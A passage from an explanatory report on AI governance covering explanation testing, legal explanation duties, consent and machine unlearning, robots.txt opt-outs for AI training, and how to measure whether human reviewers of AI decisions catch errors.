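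| Spot the model's mistakes | Whether people know when to reject its output |
| Act on the explanation | Whether the decision improves, or the applicant qualifies next time |

An explanation that helps people with one task may not help them with another. Suppose loan officers predict the bank's score correctly for 70 of 100 applicants without explanations and for 85 with them. The tester then plants 20 wrong refusals, and the officers catch 12 without explanations and 8 with them. The explanations have made the officers better at predicting the score but worse at checking it. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with a similar result, in which people using a supposedly interpretable model could become less able to detect and correct its mistakes.

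The choice of participants matters as much as the choice of task. A chart of Shapley values may be clear to data scientists but not to most loan applicants. Yet in work by Kaur and colleagues, cited by Krishna and colleagues, even data scientists misunderstood popular explanation tools and struggled to use them to find faults in models.

Asking people whether they liked an explanation or found it helpful is much cheaper than testing them on a task. Their answers can reveal that a refusal letter is confusing, but they are a poor substitute for a task because people cannot tell whether an explanation is true by reading it. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, some of the pictures still looked plausible when they came from models trained on random labels. People also give higher satisfaction ratings to explanations that match what they expect, so a false statement that the bank refused someone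 for her low income might score better than an accurate but surprising one.

A bank can partly test its advice to applicants without participants, by making the suggested change in its records and running the model again. If the applicant still fails, the advice was wrong. If she passes, the bank still has to find out whether people in her position can make that change.

### What the law counts as an adequate explanation

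Courts and legislators have set their own standards. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the GDPR entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible so that they can contest the decision.

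Handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this duty. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision that relies on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the listed high-risk uses, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. The high-risk rules for the listed uses start in December 2027, so it will probably be some time before courts settle how much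 detail Article 86 requires.

US law focuses on the reasons lenders give for refusing credit. According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The US consumer finance regulator confirmed in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons also applies when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty remains.

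| Legal standard | Faithfulness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | The procedure and principles "actually applied" | Intelligible enough to contest the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | "Clear and meaningful" |
| US Regulation B | The factors "actually considered or scored" | Specific reasons, without an account of how they counted |

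All three standards require some form of faithfulness, but none specifies a measure or a threshold. None sets an explicit test of stability or requires companies to test their explanations on people. *Building Responsible AI Systems* (Riabokon, 2026) considers how SHAP and LIME may help organisations meet the GDPR and the AI Act. Using such a tool does not prove compliance, since the two can give different reasons for the same refusal.

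Article 86 also covers the decision itself, whereas the technical tests examine only the model. If a loan officer refused an applicant for a reason unrelated to her score, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the score would give the wrong reason for the refusal.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, calculates Shapley values using an approved applicant as the reference, and reports the factors with the largest values. In the bank researchers' example, the reference applicant did better on every input than about three-quarters of people. Shanklin and colleagues argue that someone who only just qualified would be a better reference, because a refused applicant needs to know where she fell short.

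The choice of Shapley values is harder to settle. US refusal notices are meant to discourage discrimination, but also to help people improve their applications and correct errors. Under the Wells Fargo procedure, a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and recent applications of the applicant with the short credit history, because these have the largest Shapley values. If the bank had the wrong figure for her use of her credit limit, the notice would give her no reason to check it, although correcting that figure would lower her score by more than correcting either of the listed factors. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one changes nothing, so this ranking would list neither.

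## Consent: what counts as valid agreement and how it is checked

The woman whom the bank refused probably ticked a box on her application agreeing to the bank's use of her data. The bank may want her agreement to three things: using her records to build the next version of its loan score, assessing her with the current version, and letting the software decide without a loan officer. She could reasonably agree to the assessment, provided that an officer makes the decision, and still not want her records used to build the next version.

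Organisations sometimes treat agreement to one use as agreement to another. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to give the AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warns doctors of kidney injury. The trust argued that patients had implicitly consented because the app supported their care. The UK's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the trust had broken the law, partly because patients would not have expected the hospital to use their records for testing.

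### What the GDPR requires

Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR, and it has to meet several conditions.

| Condition | What it means | How the bank could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | She can refuse without losing something unrelated | It rejects anyone who won't let it train on their records |
| Specific | She can agree to each purpose separately | One box covers scoring, marketing and training |
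| Informed | She knows who will use which data, and why | The notice says only "to improve our services" |
| Unambiguous | She takes a clear action | The box is already ticked |
| Easy to withdraw | Withdrawing is as easy as agreeing | She can agree with a click but has to withdraw by post |

The bank must also be able to prove that she consented. Employers and public authorities find it hardest to show that consent was freely given, because people depend on them. If Amsterdam had asked benefit applicants to agree to Smart Check and turned away those who refused, the other applicants' agreement would have been weak evidence of free consent.

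The GDPR has a stricter rule for decisions made by software alone. It generally forbids them when they have legal or similarly serious effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person gives explicit consent. "Explicit" means an express statement, such as signing a sentence that says the software will decide. Even after consenting, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The EU Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The rule may therefore still apply when a bank officer makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

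### What patients should know about medical AI

Medicine's older standard, informed consent, centres on a conversation. The doctor explains the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and the patient must be capable of deciding, understand what she has heard and choose without pressure. In the UK, doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. If the same test applied to AI, a dentist would probably not need to mention software that tidies up dictated notes, but would need to mention software that recommended removing a tooth.

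*Informed consent and ethical considerations in AI for dentistry and medicine* (Allende, Ehsani and colleagues, 2026) screened 6,242 records and included 70 sources, 60 of them on medicine alone. Sixty-seven sources supported informed consent, 40 of them with qualifications, but only six offered a formal protocol for obtaining it. More than half were conceptual analyses, and another quarter were narrative reviews or book chapters.

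The review proposes three levels of communication: a notification, ordinary clinical consent that mentions the AI, and separate consent for the AI. The right level depends on what the software does, how automated and risky it is, how it uses data and how much it matters to the patient's decision. This is more practical than asking for a signature every time a hospital uses software, but nobody has tested these thresholds with patients.

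A second review, *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research* (Mihut, Cristache and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 sources. The sources broadly agree that a dentist should disclose the use of AI, take responsibility for the final decision, and explain the software's limits and any reuse of the patient's data. But some require only a mention that AI is involved, while others call for telling patients how well the software has performed in tests and whether it may be biased.

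The sources also do not clearly separate treatment from research when a supplier keeps a patient's X-ray to improve its software. Consent to treatment does not cover that reuse, but Mihut and colleagues found no source that explains how to handle both kinds of consent in a single appointment.

There is very little evidence about what dentists tell patients or what patients understand. Only seven of the 30 sources had empirical data. Six recorded the views of clinicians or experts, and in the seventh, oral surgeons rated consent forms written by AI. The one trial of a structured consent tool involved 12 dentists and no patients.

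### Testing whether people understood and chose

A signed form proves only that somebody signed it. One cheap check is a readability formula. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A notice with 300 words, 12 sentences and 510 syllables scores 14.2, which is university level. If the bank rewrites it in the same number of words but with 20 sentences and 420 syllables, the score falls to 6.8. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so "We may use your data to help us" gets an excellent score even though the applicant learns almost nothing from it.

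A comprehension test is better evidence of understanding than a signature. A hospital could test whether patients know if it may still use their scans to train software after they leave. If 90 of 100 patients sign the consent form but only 40 of the 100 answer correctly, at least 50 signed without understanding that point. The GDPR sets no pass mark for such a test.

Refusal rates are hard to interpret. If 2% of customers opt out, the other 98% may be content, or they may never have found the opt-out button. A tester can separate these explanations by showing different designs to similar groups. Midas Nouwens and colleagues tested cookie notices this way in 2020 and found that removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants, but the effect was large, and people's views on privacy had not changed between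 designs.

Testers can also check whether withdrawal works by giving consent, withdrawing it and finding out what happens to their data. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo app company Everalbum promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts but kept them. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

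### Withdrawing data from a trained model

A bank can easily delete a customer's record from a database, but removing the record's influence from a model trained on it is harder. Training slightly adjusts many of the model's internal numbers for each example, so no single number holds her record. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent stops future use of her data but does not make earlier use unlawful. Whether the bank must also change a finished model depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in December 2024 that regulators have to judge this case by case.

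The surest remedy is to retrain the model without her data. This might take minutes for a loan-scoring model, but for a large language model it could take months and be very expensive. Machine unlearning is meant to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on her data, with less time and money than retraining.

In 2019, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data before training, so that the bank has less to retrain when someone withdraws. Suppose the bank divides a million records into 20 equal parts, trains a small model on each and combines their predictions. If one customer withdraws, the bank retrains only one small model, which is 5% of the work. But if 20 customers withdraw together, their records will be spread over about 13 parts on average, so the bank has to retrain nearly two-thirds of the models. Each small model also learns from less data, which may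 make it less accurate.

Other methods adjust the finished model to suppress what it learned. They need less computing, but the material may still be in the model. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that several such methods left language models with about 21% of the knowledge the methods were supposed to remove. After routine compression, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, the figure rose to 83%. A tester should therefore compare the altered model with one trained without the data, and repeat the comparison after any compression or further training.

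No method can recall copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. If a bank already retrains its scoring model every three months, it makes sense to leave out the data of everyone who has withdrawn consent and tell customers how long this will take.

### Legitimate interests: using data without consent

Companies often avoid these problems by not relying on consent. The GDPR also lets them use personal data for their "legitimate interests" if they pass a three-part test: the interest must be lawful and clearly stated, the data must be necessary to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. A bank that trains a loan-scoring model on its customers' repayments has a good case. Its case would be much weaker if it gave those records to a chatbot developer, because few customers would expect that.

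People can object, although the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds. Sensitive data, such as health records, need a further legal basis. In its 2024 opinion, the Board accepted that AI developers can in principle rely on legitimate interests, and suggested safeguards such as letting people object before training starts.

The practical difference is what happens to people who do nothing. Suppose a company emails 100 users about training AI on their data, and five agree, five refuse and 90 ignore the message. The company can use five people's data if its legal ground is consent, and 95 people's if it is legitimate interests. Meta relied on legitimate interests in 2025, when it began training on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU and gave them a form to object. A court in Cologne declined to stop it in a preliminary ruling that May.

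A company that relies on legitimate interests instead of consent judges for itself whether its interest outweighs the interests of the people whose data it uses, at least until a regulator or court examines that judgment. Defenders of this approach rightly point out that no developer could contact everyone mentioned on the public web, and that a fraud detection system would fail if fraudsters could opt out. But the company's interest does not outweigh people's interests just because asking them is difficult.

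### robots.txt and other refusals that machines can read

Website owners can use a robots.txt file to refuse crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The file tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. The method dates from the 1990s and relies on crawler operators choosing to comply. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* that, under the technical standard, robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization".

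*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the best-known audit of these files, examined 14,000 web domains behind three popular training datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group. In the year to April 2024, the share of text from sites that completely barred at least one major AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1% to between 5 and 7%, and from under 3% to between 20 and 33% among the largest and most important sites. Restrictions varied by developer. In one dataset's largest sites, 25.9% of the text was off limits to OpenAI but only 4.1% to Meta, probably because site owners had to know each crawler's name to block it. Many sites' terms of service also conflicted with their robots.txt files.

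Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, they changed the file on one busy university website every two weeks and recorded what the crawlers did. The table shows the share of each crawler's requests that followed the rules.

| Crawler | Operator promises to obey | Most of the site off limits | Whole site off limits |
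|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0% | 3% |

Some of the violations may come from impostors, because any program can call itself GPTBot. Applebot may have scored low because it was following the rules for Google's crawler. According to Apple's documentation, it does this when a file names Google's crawler but not Applebot, and the test files let Google's crawler in. The results come from one site in early 2025, but they show that a refusal works only if the crawler's operator chooses to respect it.

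The newest proposals let a site refuse a purpose instead of listing crawlers.

| Form of refusal | What the site writes | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| By crawler | `User-agent: GPTBot` then `Disallow: /` | Visits by one crawler |
| Shared training signal | `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training` then `Disallow: /` | Training by companies that support the signal |
| Draft internet standard | `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` | Training of generative models |

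The draft standard comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical rules for the internet. Its working group was "back to square one" in November 2025 after failing to agree on an earlier text, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025). The August 2026 version, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, covers only training and search and still lacks consensus. If a website states no preference, the draft records it as "unknown", and it lets recipients choose whether to follow any preference.

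On 30 October 2026, before the IETF had finished its work, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour the shared training signal, and Anthropic, one of whose engineers had drafted it, said it had started work on support. OpenAI promises support within months (*Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*), and Google and Microsoft plan to follow in 2027. Meta has made no commitment (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*).

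Kessler (2026) explains in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that a site that already bars all crawlers will not count as having refused training, because the draft requires a rule that names the training signal. At Google, refusing training will by default also stop the Gemini app from using the site for its answers, unless the owner adds a separate rule. The GDPR requires consent to be specific in order to prevent this kind of bundling. The companies have also not promised to avoid buying pages from other scrapers that ignored the signal.

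Publishers block AI crawlers much more often than other businesses do. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the news industry's standards body, IPTC, found that 38% of about 500 publishers blocked GPTBot, though half blocked no AI crawler at all. Mehri and colleagues, who sell measurements of companies' visibility in AI answers, found that only 18 of 569 start-up websites blocked any training crawler in October 2026. The absence of a block may reflect approval when a software company wants chatbots to know about its product, but a retired blogger may simply never have heard of robots.txt.

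EU copyright law allows people to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, so an owner's silence can have legal consequences. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court rejected a photographer's claim because a refusal in a website's ordinary terms of use was not machine-readable with the technology of 2021. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU Court of Justice gave a non-binding opinion on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) finds that training a language model involves copying protected works, but that the general limits on copyright exceptions do not require a narrower reading of this one. It also treats the training questions as hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's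 articles.

Whoever runs the website controls all these signals, but that may not be the person who made the work or appears in it. OpenAI called robots.txt incomplete for this reason in a position paper. In 2024 it promised Media Manager, a tool that would let creators register their preferences directly, but it had not released the tool seven months later, according to *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025).

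### Objections to consent, and what could replace it

People cannot read everything they agree to. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every site she visited. A chatbot could now summarise the policies for her, but she would still have no bargaining power to change their terms.

Refusing consent may not protect a person, because other people's data can reveal information about her. A hospital could train a model on 10,000 consenting patients and learn that a certain pattern of prescriptions usually means early dementia. If it then applied the model to a patient who had refused to take part in training, it could infer something she had never disclosed. Her refusal did not stop the hospital from using the model on her, which is one reason to ask patients separately about training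 a model on their data and using a model on them.

Refusal can also harm the party that refuses. Microsoft warns publishers that if they stop its AI products from retrieving their pages for answers, they may become less visible in those products. A small publisher that depends on such traffic has the right to refuse but can't realistically use it.

One proposed replacement for consent is to limit what organisations may do, whether or not people agree. The EU AI Act already bans most emotion recognition at work, even if employees consent. Critics reply that such bans are paternalistic, and that a patient with a rare disease may want to share data that a cautious law would restrict. This is a good argument for leaving medical research open to volunteers, but it is much weaker where people agree because they need a job or a loan.

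Another proposal is to let a group negotiate, as unions do over pay. A patients' association could read the contract, hire an expert and refuse on behalf of thousands of people, which would give it bargaining power that no individual has. But its members may disagree, so each would still need a way to opt out.

Tiered and dynamic consent would improve individual choice by letting people choose among levels of data sharing and change their minds later. Mihut and colleagues found no study in dentistry that tested whether patients understand these models or whether clinics have time for them. The models seem worth trying for a few consequential choices, such as whether a hospital may train software on a patient's scans. If every website and app used them, they would add to the reading that people already skip.

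## Human oversight: what makes it meaningful and how it is measured

A loan applicant may let a bank's software assess her on condition that a loan officer makes the decision. The condition protects her only if the officer can recognise a mistaken score and is able and willing to overrule it. If he approves whatever the software recommends, the software is in effect making the decision, which she did not agree to.

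*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. People have to monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and their oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. On this definition, somebody has to have the job of overseeing the system, along with the training and time to do it, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake doesn't count.

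### Three arrangements

| Arrangement | At the bank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each decision ("human in the loop") | A loan officer signs every refusal | It takes time for every case, so the officer may stop checking properly |
| A person monitors and can intervene ("human on the loop") | The software decides, and an analyst watches for faults and can pause it | Some bad decisions take effect before anyone notices |
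| A body supervises the system as a whole ("human in command") | A committee reviews the results every quarter and can withdraw the system | It comes too late for people the bank has already refused |

These arrangements catch different problems, so one can't replace another. An officer who sees one application at a time can spot a mistyped income that the committee would never notice, but he can't see, as the committee can, that the software refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men.

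Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of overseers who share information. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI system's mistake in one patient's report and also reports it. A safety officer looks for similar mistakes across patients, and the clinical lead can suspend the system for the conditions it handles badly. But more overseers are not always better. When the team applied its framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, it found a risk that neither would feel fully responsible.

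### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It will apply to credit scoring and other listed high-risk uses from December 2027. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things that overseers must be able to do.

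| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The officer knows that the score is unreliable for people with short credit histories |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | His training includes convincing scores that turned out to be wrong |
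| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | He knows that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of default |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | He can approve an applicant who scored 65 |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | He can halt automatic refusals and send applications to staff |

The provider has to enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the details will vary by system. Item (b) is the weakest, because an officer who is aware of automation bias could still follow every score. Items (d) and (e) are easier to check, but an override button is little use to someone who lacks the authority to press it. A separate article therefore requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

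Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the list covers the system's output but not its input. An officer might interpret a score correctly and still not notice that it is based on the applicant's income from before she lost her job.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker independently rejects 60% of false matches and 10% of true ones, only 16% of false matches get past both (0.4 × 0.4), but the pair also rejects 19% of true matches. The extra protection mostly disappears if the second checker tends to copy the first.

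### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions made by software alone, so it does not cover decisions in which a person really took part. Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators finalised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the restrictions just by having an employee click "confirm" at the end. Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

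The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

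In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice considered credit scores produced by the German agency SCHUFA. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score to the applicant, and the bank generally could not. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the GDPR's exceptions applies.

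The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong, and a high rate of agreement between officers and the score doesn't necessarily show strong reliance. If a score leads to the right decision 95% of the time, an officer who judged every application perfectly on his own would also agree with it 95% of the time. The bank could learn more by asking officers to record their own view of some applications before they see the score. If officers then nearly always abandon their view when the score differs from it, the score in effect determines the decision.

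### Tracking and tracing

One influential philosophical account of what makes human involvement meaningful comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments supported human control without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that a person's presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. The paper sets two conditions for meaningful control, called tracking and tracing.

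A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that it would act differently if they changed. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It labelled those photographs correctly but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A loan score that relied heavily on postcodes could fail in the same way, because it would barely change if the applicant's finances improved.

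Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the bank's developers know that the score works badly for self-employed people but assume that the loan officers will correct it. The officers accept responsibility for their decisions but think the score works equally well for everyone. Between them, the developers and officers know everything the bank needs to know, but the condition fails because no single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility.

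This account does not require a person to approve each decision. A self-driving car could be under meaningful control if it reliably followed the traffic rules that legislators had set and some person met the tracing condition. Control also does not guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon unlawfully may be fully in control of it. Meaningful control, on this account, is hard to measure because someone first has to decide whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them.

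### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. To reduce risk, an overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to see when and how to act, enough self-control to follow through, and intentions that fit the job. They argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. The fourth is necessary because a responsible person can still do the job badly on purpose. A racist overseer, for example, could override a university's admissions software whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

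All four are matters of degree, and working conditions affect them. Fatigue reduces an overseer's self-control and knowledge, while extreme time pressure can remove the power to act. Accountability may make overseers more careful by requiring them to justify their decisions, but if they have to file a report only when they override the system, they may let a doubtful output stand.

Both accounts can be applied to a clerk who reviews 300 of the bank's recommendations in a 7.5-hour day, which gives him 90 seconds for each.

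| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Tracking | The score takes no account of an applicant's letter about a missed payment, and the clerk has no time to read it |
| Tracing | The developers know the score's limits, the clerk takes the blame, and nobody does both |
| Power to act | The clerk has an override button, but his manager reverses most of his overrides |
| Knowledge | He sees the score but not the data behind it, and never learns which loans people repaid |
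| Self-control | His attention drifts after hours of correct recommendations |
| Fitting intentions | He is trying to reach a daily target, and overrides slow him down |

The two accounts can give different results for the same bank. If the bank made a senior risk manager responsible for the score and she understood it well, it could meet the tracing condition, but the clerk's job would be unchanged and the clerk would still be an ineffective overseer. Tracing is therefore a better guide to whether someone will answer for a bad decision, and the four conditions to whether the clerk will stop it.

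Giving reviewers fewer cases would probably improve oversight more than telling them to concentrate. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses.

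If the bank sent the clerk only the 60 most doubtful cases, he would have seven and a half minutes for each. The other 240 would go through unchecked, so someone should also review a random sample of those in case the method for choosing doubtful cases misses a type of error.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Organisations can easily record a reviewer's override rate, which is the share of outputs the reviewer changes, and the time spent on each case. A reviewer cannot read a ten-page file in four seconds, but a recorded time of ten minutes doesn't prove that the reviewer read it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking both figures along with the reasons for overrides, and warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily good.

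Two further measures show whether the reviewer's changes are right. The hit rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 approve-or-refuse decisions, and 50 are wrong. The reviewer catches 60% of the errors and reverses 10% of the correct decisions.

| | System was wrong | System was right |
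|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reverses the decision | 30 | 95 |
| Reviewer accepts the decision | 20 | 855 |

After the review, 20 of the original 50 errors remain and the reviewer has added 95, for a total of 115. He corrects most of the system's errors and leaves 90% of its correct decisions unchanged, but the number of errors still more than doubles because the system makes 19 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones.

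Let e be the system's error rate, h the reviewer's hit rate and f his false alarm rate. Review reduces the number of errors only if

h × e > f × (1 − e), or f < h × e/(1 − e)

Here the limit is 0.6 × 0.05/0.95, or about 3.2%. If the system improved to ten errors in 1,000 decisions, the limit would fall to about 0.6%. A reviewer who was useful when the bank introduced the system could therefore become harmful as the system improved, even if his own behaviour stayed the same.

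The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If each error the reviewer catches would have done five times as much harm as a wrongful reversal, the 30 corrections would outweigh the 95 new mistakes, and the limit would rise to about 16%. The bank should set that ratio before it sees the reviewer's results, since almost any reviewer looks useful under some ratio. If there are more than two possible decisions, the reviewer may also spot an error but replace it with a different one.

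The override rate reveals very little of this. In the next table, three reviewers each reverse 50 of the same 1,000 decisions.

| | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Reviewer B | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Reviewer C | 5 | 45 | 90 |

All three have an override rate of 5%, the same as the system's error rate, yet A removes more than half the errors, B does not reduce them and C greatly increases them. An override rate can prove harm only in extreme cases. If a system makes 50 errors and the reviewer reverses more than 100 decisions, he must be adding more errors than he removes, but the bank can tell this only if it knows how many errors the system made.

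### Separating skill from suspicion

A reviewer can raise his hit rate just by rejecting more outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the ability to tell right from wrong outputs from the readiness to reject them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to finding both inaccurate and unfair outputs. The two quantities are

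sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, lower rates become negative and higher rates positive. A sensitivity of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. A higher criterion means the reviewer is more reluctant to reject outputs.

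For the reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53. A colleague who catches 80% of errors but also rejects 24.4% of correct outputs has the same sensitivity. She is just more inclined to reject outputs, and she would leave the bank with about 242 errors. Reviewer A in the table above has a sensitivity of about 3.1.

Under the standard model, which assumes bell curves of equal width, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.53 could remove at most about three of the 50 errors, even with the best criterion. The bank could stop him from doing damage by telling him to override less, but to make him useful it would have to give him better information, training or more time.

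*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as reviewers, also records whether a reviewer who rejects a wrong output identifies what is wrong with it. This helps distinguish reviewers who found the error from those who rejected the output by luck. The same check would also be useful with human reviewers, because an officer who rejects every score will reject all the wrong ones without knowing why they are wrong.

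### Getting measurements that can be trusted

To calculate hit and false alarm rates, the bank needs to know which outputs were wrong. It can plant cases with known answers among the reviewer's ordinary work, or have a panel of experts recheck a random sample. With only 50 errors, a measured hit rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 75%. Planting more errors gives a more precise figure but may make the reviewer more alert than usual.

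Reviewers also change with experience. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decision-making addressed this. It proposes measuring several effects separately. Suppose a bank's officers decide 80 of 100 cases correctly without a tool and 90 on the day they first receive it, but only 84 after six months of use. The immediate effect is a gain of ten, which is all a one-day trial would measure. Habituation then reduces the gain by six, leaving an overall gain of four. If the bank takes the tool away and the same officers decide only 76 correctly, they have also lost some of their own skill.

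The law does not yet specify which measurements are enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. An auditor can quickly check that a stop button exists and that the overseer attended training, but neither shows that the overseer catches errors. An experiment can show that, but it is expensive, applies mainly to the setting tested and may need repeating after each update. The paper suggests combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. For a system that refuses people loans or benefits, a modest test with planted errors seems a reasonable minimum, because a checklist would pass a clerk who has only 90 seconds to review each case.

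AI agents carry out many steps on their own, which makes it harder for people to review everything they do. An organisation therefore needs to know how much human review it must pay for to reach a given level of reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 10,000 tasks, that is a difference of 960 reviews, which a buyer would not have expected from the accuracy figures alone.

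## What happens when people oversee AI decisions

Researchers have studied whether people who review AI decisions in courts, banks, hospitals and software companies remove more errors than they add. The results vary with the setting, but people are often poor at telling when the AI's advice is wrong.

### Pretrial risk scores

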